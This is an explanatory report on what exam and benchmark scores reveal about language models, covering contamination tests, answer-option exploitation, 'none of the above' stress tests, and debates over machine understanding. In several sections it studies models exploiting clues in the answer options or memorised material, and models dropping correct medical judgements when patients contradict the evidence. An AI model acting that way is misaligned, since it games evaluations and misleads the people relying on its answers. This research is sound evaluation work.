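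Small differences between scores near the maximum are mostly chance. Suppose one model would get 97% of all possible Level I questions right and another 96%. On a 180-question exam, the better model would be ahead by about two questions on average. If the models make their mistakes independently, the weaker one would tie or beat the better one on about 35% of exams. A longer exam would distinguish them more reliably, but most of the extra questions wouldn't help because both models would answer them correctly.

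The effective ceiling can also be lower than 100%, because some answer keys are open to dispute. Patel and colleagues give an example from Level I about the theorem that, without taxes, a company's mix of debt and shares does not affect its total value. GPT-5 chose the answer that a rise in the cost of equity exactly offsets the use of cheaper debt. The official answer was that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases. Both statements are true in the theory, and GPT-5 correctly attributed the official answer to a companion theorem. A few questions like this hardly matter when a model scores 80%, but they could account for a good share of the remaining errors when it scores 97%.

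Scores can also bunch together well below full marks. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) listed the top three models at 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30%. LegalBench is a benchmark of legal reasoning tasks rather than a professional exam. The models may share weaknesses, or the answer key may be wrong for some of the questions they missed. Finding out which would require examining the mistakes. Grading on a curve also has a ceiling, because a model that already gets an A+ cannot get a higher grade.

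A high score is less useful as evidence when many models score near the maximum. If every leading model scores about 96%, the likelihood ratio for that score is close to 1 for any claim that is true of some of these models and false of others. The score still separates them from GPT-4, but a firm cannot use it to choose between them. The exam also cannot show whether next year's model is better unless it includes harder questions or written tasks that still produce a spread of marks.

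### A smaller model on a reactor-operator exam

Exams that are too easy for the leading models can still be hard for others. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on a single workstation. They chose it because nuclear plants often cannot send their data to an outside company. The model took the general knowledge part of the exam for US nuclear reactor operators, which covers reactor theory, components and thermodynamics. Each test has 50 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80%, with no rounding up. The researchers used 14 past tests from 2015 to 2021, seven for each of the two main reactor types.

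One attempt to improve the model added relevant passages from government handbooks to each question. The other trained the model further on 3,577 practice questions, with explanations written by a stronger model.

| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| With handbook passages | 62.3% | 0 of 14 |
| With further training | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
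| With both | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |

The best version passed more than half of the papers, although its overall score was just below the pass mark. Chance alone could produce that pattern. A candidate with an 80% chance of getting each question right would pass a 50-question paper about 58% of the time, or roughly 8 papers in 14. Someone who reported only one of the eight papers the model passed could truthfully say that it had passed the exam. Hwang and colleagues do not claim this, and they note that nobody would call a human candidate with this record reliably qualified.

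Further training raised the model's accuracy on text-only questions from 47% to 78%, but its accuracy on questions with diagrams fell from 71% to 65%, a decline the overall score did not show. The training had changed only the parts of the model that handle language.

The test was harder for the model than for people in one respect. The examiners took 40 of the 50 questions on each paper directly from a public question bank, so human candidates could have practised on the exact questions they later faced, but Hwang and colleagues removed those questions from the model's training set. But the test covered less than a licence requires. Human operators must also pass a written exam on their own plant and an operating test, and the general paper has no questions on emergency operating procedures.

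## Tests for memorised answers and shortcuts

A model can get a high exam score without the ability that examiners want to measure. It may recall answers that appeared in its training data, a problem called contamination, or it may use a shortcut, such as a clue in the wording of the options, that would not exist in practice. Researchers change the test and compare the scores to distinguish recall and shortcuts from real knowledge.

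| Change to the test | If the model remembers answers | If it uses clues in the options | If it knows the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use questions written after its training | Score falls | No change | No change |
| Shuffle the options | Falls if it remembers letters | Falls if position is the clue | No change |
| Take the options away | Little change | Falls | Falls somewhat |
| Remove a fact that the answer depends on | Little change | Little change | Falls |

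### GPT-4 and the dated coding problems

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a case for contamination soon after GPT-4's release, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023). They used evidence from Codeforces, a programming contest website, because its problems are dated. Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 20 problems, the chance that all ten would be old problems was 1 in 184,756.

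Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different weeks of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. According to its developer, GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, a date known as its knowledge cut-off. The problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week. GPT-4 could also produce a link to the contest where a problem had appeared when given only the problem's title, although it had no internet access.

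OpenAI checked its exam questions for contamination by searching for matching text. It removed spaces and symbols from each question, took three random strings of 50 characters, and treated the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this would miss a question with changed names and numbers. In a 900-character question with one changed digit, almost every 50-character string would still match. With ten changed characters spread evenly through the text, the check would miss the question about 20% of the time, and it would always miss a complete paraphrase.

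Narayanan and Kapoor could not repeat the Codeforces test on most exams because they had no clear way to separate old questions from new ones. Only the written questions on the bar exam were new, but they thought the exam was an exception because OpenAI's partners seemed to have used a new one.

They also argued that memorisation is a matter of degree and can help a model even without exact copies of the test questions. The huge number of exam questions in a model's training data includes something similar to almost any new one, so the model can answer with shallower reasoning than a person needs. They added that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little to practical skills.

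### An LSAT from after the cut-off

The LSAT allows the same comparison of old and new questions, because LSAC publishes one past test each year. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Bonmu Ku gave the April 2025 test to eight reasoning models with stated training cut-offs between December 2023 and March 2025. The test has 77 questions, 50 on logical reasoning and 27 on reading comprehension. Ku also used 1,037 questions from ten older tests, which the models could have seen in training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the six strongest models.

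| Model | April 2025 test | April 2025 test, options shuffled | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 97.4 | 98.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2 | 94.8 | 93.2 |

A model that relied on remembered answers should do better on the older tests. None of these six models scored more than 2.5 percentage points higher on them, a difference of about two questions on the April test. This comparison can't rule out a small benefit from memory, because a model that answers 98% of new questions correctly has almost no room to do better on old ones. But it does show that the models could do nearly as well without remembered answers.

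The perfect score was partly luck. Kimi K2 Thinking had 97.2% accuracy on the older tests. A model with that accuracy would get all 77 questions right about 11% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Kimi made three mistakes when Ku told it to reply with the letter only. DeepSeek-R1 made one mistake with the plain question and none with either of the other two prompts.

Ku's three prompts were the plain question, a role as an expert LSAT teacher with instructions on how to eliminate options, and an order to give only the answer's letter. On the older tests, the choice of prompt changed the six models' scores by less than a percentage point, and shuffling the options changed them by no more than 0.3 points. Shuffling also hardly changed the overall scores of two much smaller models, but unlike the six, they switched between right and wrong answers on 25% to 30% of the questions.

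Turning off the models' intermediate reasoning steps, or thinking phase, made a clearer difference. Ku could do this for only two models. On the April test, GPT-5 fell from 98.7% to 93.5% and Claude Opus 4 from 98.7% to 90.9%. On the older tests they lost 3.4 and 2.5 points, mostly in logical reasoning. Such losses would be surprising if the models were simply recalling answer letters. But both models still got more than 90% right without the thinking phase, so most of the questions didn't require it.

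The study's main weakness is that it relies on developers' stated training cut-offs, which outsiders can't easily check. OpenAI and Moonshot AI released GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking months after the April test, and later stages of training can include text from after the stated cut-off. QwQ-32B provides stronger evidence against memorisation, because Alibaba released it in March 2025, before anyone sat the test, and it still scored 92.2%, about the same as on the older tests. The conditions were also easier than in a real exam. Ku gave the models one question at a time, even when several questions shared a passage, while human candidates work through whole sections under a time limit.

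### Clues in the answer options

Ku's shuffling shows that the leading models don't depend on the position of the right answer, but they could still use the content of the options. Someone who can't solve an equation, for example, can try each option in it until one works. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from having options. Their measure, which they call exploitation, can be written as:

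E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

Here A_MC is the score with k options, and A_FT is the score on the same questions without options. The part in square brackets is the score a model would get with options if it guessed at random on the questions it gets wrong without them. If a model gets 80% without options, random guessing among four options would raise this to 85%. If it scores 90% with options, the remaining 5 points come from something in the options.

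Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models that could reason after seeing the answer options tended to do significantly better than they did without options, and harder distractors did not reliably remove this advantage. When models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they could answer without options. Most exam scores for reasoning models, including those on the CFA exams, come from questions that show the options from the start.

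The effect also appears on private questions, where contamination is less likely. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini answered every question in a private set of dermatology cases correctly with options, but only 84.8% without them. If each question had four options, guessing at random on the questions it missed would raise its score to about 88.6%, so the options added about 11 points beyond what guessing would.

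Using the answer options can be legitimate, since people also eliminate wrong answers and recognising a diagnosis takes some medical knowledge. But elimination can hide mistakes. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* examined the reasons that four small open models gave for rejecting wrong options on Spain's MIR exam. Between 13% and 38% of their correct answers involved rejecting a wrong option for an incorrect reason. Patients don't arrive with a list of possible diagnoses, so an advantage that comes from seeing the options will not carry over to practice.

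### Replacing the right answer

Another test removes the right answer and leaves only the wrong options. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* with an invented patient who has pain in the lower right abdomen and a scan showing a dilated, inflamed appendix. The task is to choose the most likely diagnosis.

| Option | Original item | Changed item |
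|---|---|---|
| A | **Appendicitis** | **None of the above** |
| B | Cholecystitis | Cholecystitis |
| C | Pancreatitis | Pancreatitis |
| D | Diverticulitis | Diverticulitis |

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reason or match familiar patterns. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In their published example, the original answer was "Reassurance". A doctor who can diagnose appendicitis should be able to see when it is missing from the options. A clinician checked the changed questions, and the 68 in which the new option was correct were kept. The models were instructed to reason step by step.

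| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Fewer correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 26 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text assigns the three middle losses differently among Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, so those rows may be mixed up. The text and table agree on the other three models, including the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least.

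Bedi and colleagues interpreted the losses as a sign of pattern matching, but the losses are not good evidence of memorised answers. A model that had memorised the text of the right answer could detect that it was missing, and one that had memorised only the letter would still choose correctly if the new option had the same letter. The losses fit better with a model that picks the most plausible option listed without checking whether it is right.

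People may have the same weakness, and the study had no human comparison group. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists "none of the above" among the flaws that can make questions harder than examiners intended. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* explains that the option causes trouble when a question calls for judgement, because candidates have to compare each option with every possible answer that isn't listed, rather than just choose the best one listed.

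*Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* (Little, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that asked the same trivia questions in two formats. People answered more questions correctly when they had to recall the answer than when "none of the above" was the right option. They avoided that option even when they could have produced the answer. In Little's own experiments, "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer, which did not significantly change scores.

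Doctors would therefore probably lose some marks on Bedi and colleagues' questions too, but the study can't show how many. The comparison between models is more informative because they all answered the same questions. A general tendency to avoid "none of the above" doesn't explain why Llama 3.3 lost 38 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost only 9.

Newer reasoning models have done better on a similar test. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, gave 100 MedQA questions to four models, which scored 92% to 96% on the original versions. Shuffling the options did not detectably reduce their accuracy. When Afrasyab removed the right answer, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose a wrong option on 6% of questions, Grok 4.3 on 11%, GPT-5.5 on 12% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18%. The prompt made the test easier by telling the models that the answer might not be listed. But the removal was automatic,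 without the clinician's check that cut Bedi and colleagues' set from 100 questions to 68, so some choices counted as wrong may have been defensible.

The problem is worse when models must answer without reasoning. Du and colleagues tested 23 models this way on 2,382 questions, and replacing the right answer lowered the accuracy of 21 of them. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy, for example, fell from 82.3% to 65.9%. It indicated that the answer was missing in only about 70% of the questions it had first answered correctly.

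Results also depend heavily on the questions and instructions. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes 18 cases where the right diagnosis was not among the original options. GPT-6 Luna chose "None of the above" in four of them, and most of the other models never chose it. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), eleven models were allowed to answer "none" on questions with no right option, but they still gave a false answer between 12% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the model.

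### Microsoft's stress tests

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested whether models use shortcuts to answer medical questions that include images. They ran six stress tests on six models, using questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy in the five tests that changed the questions.

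| Change | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 1,141 from JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed | 743 from NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed | 175 from NEJM that require the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options shuffled, no image | The same 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Options shuffled, with image | The same 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| All four distractors replaced, no image | The same 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
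| All four distractors replaced, with image | The same 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Image swapped for one that fits a distractor | 40 from NEJM | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Clinicians judged that most of the JAMA questions could be answered from the text, so the small loss on them is not evidence of a shortcut. The NEJM questions are more informative. Without images, GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 correctly, whereas random guessing would get about 35. In one question, the only text was "What is the diagnosis?" and the options carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. GPT-5 still chose dermatomyositis, the correct answer.

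GPT-5 may have remembered some of these questions, since many are online, or the options may have contained clues. Without the images, replacing the distractors with irrelevant ones from other questions reduced its accuracy to chance. This result doesn't show which explanation is right. When the text is only "What is the diagnosis?", only the options identify the question, so changing them removes anything that might have triggered a memory as well as any clues. With the images, the same change made the questions easier, as it would for a person.

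Gu and colleagues also took the effect of shuffling as evidence of a shortcut. After shuffling, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of 175 questions correctly without images and eight more with images. Chance could explain much of both changes, and Ku and Afrasyab found no meaningful effect of shuffling on leading models when the questions were complete.

The swapped images are better evidence that the models misread pictures or favour familiar answers. Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that made a distractor correct. In the dermatomyositis question, GPT-5 correctly switched to endocarditis and lichen planus when the images showed those conditions, but still answered dermatomyositis when the image showed porphyria. Its overall accuracy of 51.7% is far above chance, so it often used the new image. The researchers acknowledge that the replacement images may also have been harder to interpret.

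The models were told to give only the chosen option and its letter. This is only a limited concern for reasoning, because Ku found that a similar instruction did not noticeably lower the scores of models with a thinking phase. But the required format also left no way to say that an image was missing. GPT-4o often refused to answer anyway, and so scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images. These cautious refusals were marked as failures, whereas a person taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers would be wise to guess.

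Afrasyab tested four newer models on questions from which he had removed the description of the patient, and added an option for "not enough information". The models still chose a medical answer on 10% to 20% of the questions. He also cut half of the last message in 50 health conversations. Models from other companies judged the replies too confident in 8% of cases for Claude Opus 4.8, the lowest rate, and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the highest. These rates are rough because some of the shortened messages could still be answered safely and the AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians.

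In their sixth test, Gu and colleagues examined the models' explanations and found some correct answers with invented descriptions of the images.

### New questions and human comparisons

Some researchers have written new questions and tested both models and people on them. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which suggests a brain bleed, but who was born without a brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%. Because the questions needed only basic clinical knowledge, this gap is stronger evidence that models rely on shortcuts than a drop in a model's score with no human comparison. But the models date from January 2025 or earlier,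 and most of the physicians were wrong too on 20 of the questions.

Models do much better on new questions without such traps. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models from late 2025 on 300 difficult questions that the models had written themselves. A search for identical or overlapping text found no copies from public question sets. The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7%. On a sample of 90 questions, physicians scored 85.6% and the models' combined score was 94.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The combined score counted a question as correct if at least three of the six models got it right. The models had also voted on which questions were valid, which may have removed some that they would have got wrong.

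*When AI models take the exam* compares five models with students on questions written by teachers at a Spanish university. On the 2025 final exams of four medical courses, the models averaged between 7.46 and 9.88, while the students' averages ranged from 4.28 to 7.32.

Models can still fail when a case contains conflicting information. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared seven models on clear cases and on versions that resembled the way patients talk. All seven did well on the clear versions. When patients contradicted the medical evidence, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in 9 of 40 cases. In one, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but GPT-5 dropped the diagnosis after the patient denied drinking. Irrelevant detail barely affected GPT-5, so messy text alone did not explain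 these errors.

*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) found a similar weakness in tests that included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding misleading information to medical questions reduced the models' average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Neither study shows how far doctors' accuracy would fall under the same conditions.

### Which explanations survive

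Exact recall of past exam papers can't explain most of the leading models' success. If it did, they would have scored clearly lower on the April 2025 LSAT and on newly written medical questions, but they did well on both. Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point about familiarity is harder to test, because any new exam question resembles older ones. Human candidates also prepare with past papers, so familiarity with the format is no reason to doubt that a model will do well on similar questions. Its performance on cases that depart from the usual pattern is less certain.

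Clues in the answer options remain a partial explanation for high scores. GPT-5-mini gained about 11 points from them on the dermatology questions, which is too little to account for a score above 90% but could lift a weaker model over a pass mark. Reliance on familiar patterns also remains a possible explanation. The best evidence for it is Kim and colleagues' comparison with physicians, which needs repeating on current models.

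These results strengthen the step in Kane's chain of inferences from a model's score to its expected score on similar questions. The next step, from expected score to competence, assumes that candidates answer by applying what they know to the facts. That assumption is weakest when a fact is missing or contradicts the usual pattern, and ordinary exam questions rarely test either situation.

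## Whether right answers show understanding

Saying that a model applies what it knows is close to saying that it understands the subject. But "understanding" has at least three meanings, and an exam score is better evidence for some than for others.

### Three meanings of understanding

In one sense, people understand a concept if they can use it reliably across tasks. A student who understands negligence can define it, recognise it in an unfamiliar accident, make up an example and say which change in the facts would make the example no longer negligence. Exams measure this ability directly, but a multiple-choice exam covers only a small part of it, because the only task is picking the best option.

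Understanding can also mean having an internal model of the subject, in which parts stand for things like diseases and symptoms and are linked the way those things are linked in the world. Exams provide indirect evidence of such a model. A system with a good one should do well on new questions, but so might a system that relies on shortcuts.

Understanding can also mean grasping what words mean, perhaps consciously, as people do when reading their own language but not when looking at an unknown script. An exam score is evidence of this kind of understanding only if a system without it would be less likely to get that score.

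A system can meet one standard for understanding and fail another. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework in which a machine can count as understanding on "ability-based" accounts, because it behaves well and succeeds on benchmarks, but not on "model-based" accounts, because it lacks adequate internal representations.

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the debate in 2023. They cited a survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense. Their own account is closest to the idea of an internal model. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, they take understanding to be causal knowledge about concepts and the relationships among them. They also suggested that language models might have a form of understanding unlike that of humans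 and suited to different problems.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that right answers do not show understanding. Searle, who could not read Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer also manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

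The "systems reply" is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes, rather than to the man. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Critics respond that the system he is running might understand Chinese without his noticing. The "robot reply" is that cameras and mechanical arms would connect the symbols to the world. Searle objected that a camera only supplies more symbols. Others argue that a program simulating every neuron of a Chinese speaker's brain would surely understand Chinese, but Searle disagreed. Still others argue that people judge each other's understanding by behaviour and should judge machines the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding consists of, not how anyone detects it.

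No exam result can settle this dispute. The thought experiment already assumes perfect answers, so a perfect score is no evidence against Searle's conclusion.

A related objection, made by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in 2020, is that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Stevan Harnad's symbol-grounding problem, in which a system that defines symbols only by other symbols is like a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Symbols must at some point connect to something outside language, such as perception, to have meaning. Bender and Koller's argument has less force against models that also learn from images.

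### The Todai Robot

The mathematician Noriko Arai built a system that got good exam marks without, in her view, understanding the questions. Her project began in 2011 at Japan's National Institute of Informatics and aimed to pass the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo, known as Todai. Her team wrote different programs for different subjects. In 2016, the Todai Robot scored 525 out of 950 on a mock version of the national university entrance test, when the average was about 438. That score was good enough for many Japanese universities, but not for the University of Tokyo.

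The robot did badly on questions that depended on reading a passage, and Arai said that it could not really read. She then tested schoolchildren, and many of them gave wrong answers to simple questions about sentences from their own textbooks. She suspected that they, too, were matching keywords. If so, some human candidates had been getting credit on the exams for understanding they did not have.

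Current models don't have the weakness that supported Arai's view of her robot. The leading models answer nearly all LSAT questions correctly, including those on reading passages, and don't need a separate program for each subject. Anyone who denies that these models understand what they read now needs a different argument from Arai's.

### The case for judging by performance

Some researchers think that understanding is nothing more than broad, flexible success. People say that a colleague understands contract law because she can explain it, apply it to new disputes and predict what a court will do, without first examining how her brain works. If an AI system could do all this in unfamiliar cases, it is hard to say what it would lack, except perhaps conscious experience. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, link a similar idea to philosophers who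 treat understanding as a cluster of abilities that show mastery of why something is so.

Models have some of this flexibility. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a speaker whose only praise for a colleague is that he is "always on time". Models can infer that the speaker may not think highly of him. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses results from tasks in invented languages to argue that models can abstract over meaning. But the tasks were difficult even for models with strong benchmark scores, and the paper suggests that some benchmarks do not require the abilities they are supposed to measure.

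On this view, an exam pass is relevant but limited evidence, and the remedy is to test a wider range of tasks.

### Looking at how a model gets its answer

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* that more behavioural tests will not be enough, because there are hard limits to what behaviour can reveal about intelligence. He thinks researchers should study the underlying mechanisms instead of chasing high scores.

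Queloz and Beckmann make a similar case with the example of a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model has scored 95% on a diagnosis benchmark, but a model that relied on shortcuts could have the same score. Its record on similar cases would be more useful, but the doctor can't tell which cases are similar without knowing the cause of the illness, which is what she is trying to find out. So she needs to know something about the process that produced the answer. This argument is weaker for common cases, where a long record of success can justify trust without any knowledge of the mechanism, as it does for some drugs.

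Researchers can sometimes see part of how a model reaches an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model chose visual disturbances, which is the right choice if the doctor suspects pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. The model could have reached this answer simply by associating the words of the question with the words of the answer.

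To find out, the researchers traced how the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that each represent something, activated each other. The patient's symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia and for a rival diagnosis of bile-duct or gallbladder disease. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of pre-eclampsia, including visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's first choice changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis.

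This is better evidence of an internal model of the disease than the right answer alone. But it comes from a single case, and the tracing method only approximates the model's computation.

Queloz and Beckmann also argue that a model's answers come from many mechanisms of uneven quality working in parallel. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another computes the last digit, 5, which together give 95. An examiner can test a person's ability to explain, apply or predict and infer the other two, because these abilities usually go together in people. The same inference is much riskier for a model, because each ability may depend on different mechanisms.

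### Potemkin understanding

Roschelle explains in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams* that test developers try out questions on people, keep the ones that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, and discard the rest. The questions they keep may not separate stronger models from weaker ones.

The Winograd schema is a test of common sense. In one item, a tree falls on a roof and the owner has "it" either removed or repaired. The test-taker must say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. People answer from what they know about trees and roofs, but Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* points out that models will have seen far more text about repairing roofs than about repairing trees, and can use this as a clue.

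Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this worry into a formal argument. A few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single example exposes the mistake. The argument uses these definitions:

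- X is the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples.
- An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*.
- F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have.
- A keystone is a minimal set S ⊆ X such that, for any f in F_h, if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.
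- A model has potemkin understanding if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S but f ≠ f*. Each string that it marks wrongly is a potemkin.

The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements that were only façades.

As a toy example, suppose a contract requires both an agreement and an exchange, and people misunderstand this in only two ways. Some think an agreement is enough, and others think an exchange is enough. In the table, 1 means "this is a contract" and 0 means "this is not".

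| Case | Correct answer (f*) | Person who thinks agreement is enough | Person who thinks exchange is enough | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁: Ann agrees to sell Ben her bike for $50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂: Ann promises Ben her bike as a gift, and he accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃: Ben takes Ann's bike without asking and leaves $50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄: Ben agrees to buy Ann's bike for $50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

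The set S = {x₂, x₃} is a keystone. Anyone who thinks agreement is enough fails x₂, and anyone who thinks exchange is enough fails x₃, so a person who gets both right must have the correct interpretation. The model also gets both right, but it fails x₄, which describes the same sale as x₁ from the buyer's side. No person in the example would make this mistake, so the examiner had no reason to test for it.

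Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways that people can. This condition is stronger than necessary. The exam would still work if a model's misunderstandings could be quite unlike a person's, as long as each possible misunderstanding caused at least one wrong answer. In the toy example, adding x₄ to the exam would be enough to reveal the model's misunderstanding.

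The argument challenges the inference from correct answers on exam questions to other uses of the same concept. In Kane's chain, that inference is part of the step from the expected score on similar questions to competence. The argument does not challenge the earlier step, from the actual score to that expected score.

### How often models could define a concept but not use it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They treated a correct definition as an initial sign of understanding, and the models gave one 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

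| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first rate, so that random guessing between yes and no would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote lines that did not rhyme. In a separate test, it correctly classified those lines as not rhyming.

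The results varied greatly by subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when producing or editing examples of psychological biases, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to produce an example in game theory. Some game theory tasks required more than knowing the concept. A model might have to write a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). Repeating a number or miscounting the outcomes would count as a failure to use the concept.

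The study's biggest gap is that no people did the tasks. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding even in people. Arai's findings about schoolchildren support this objection. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer it by requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on ten further questions. The researchers also give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would be unlikely to make, but these do not show how often people would fail overall.

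Assumptions about human performance can be wrong. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) argues that earlier research overestimated how well people understand simple puzzle statements and underestimated how well models do.

The potemkin results are therefore good evidence that models from early 2025 could define concepts they often failed to use, but weaker evidence that this pattern is unique to models.

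### Newer models

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models gave consistent answers. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate query it judged whether the result was an example of the concept. Across nine models, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended this approach to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 491 concepts. It scored agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones. The average of the two, 0.78, matches the overall 2025 result on this scale, although the models and concepts were different. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on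 a football pitch as an example and listed its attributes, such as being clearly marked. It then denied that the line had all of them.

Self-agreement can also make a model look better than it is. A model biased towards answering "yes" would seem consistent about its valid examples, and a model could apply a mistaken idea consistently. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models were more likely to repeat clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' scores on medical exam questions. This result is tentative because it rests on only ten models, and it did not hold when they compared concepts within the same model. But it is a reason not to treat consistency as a substitute for correctness.

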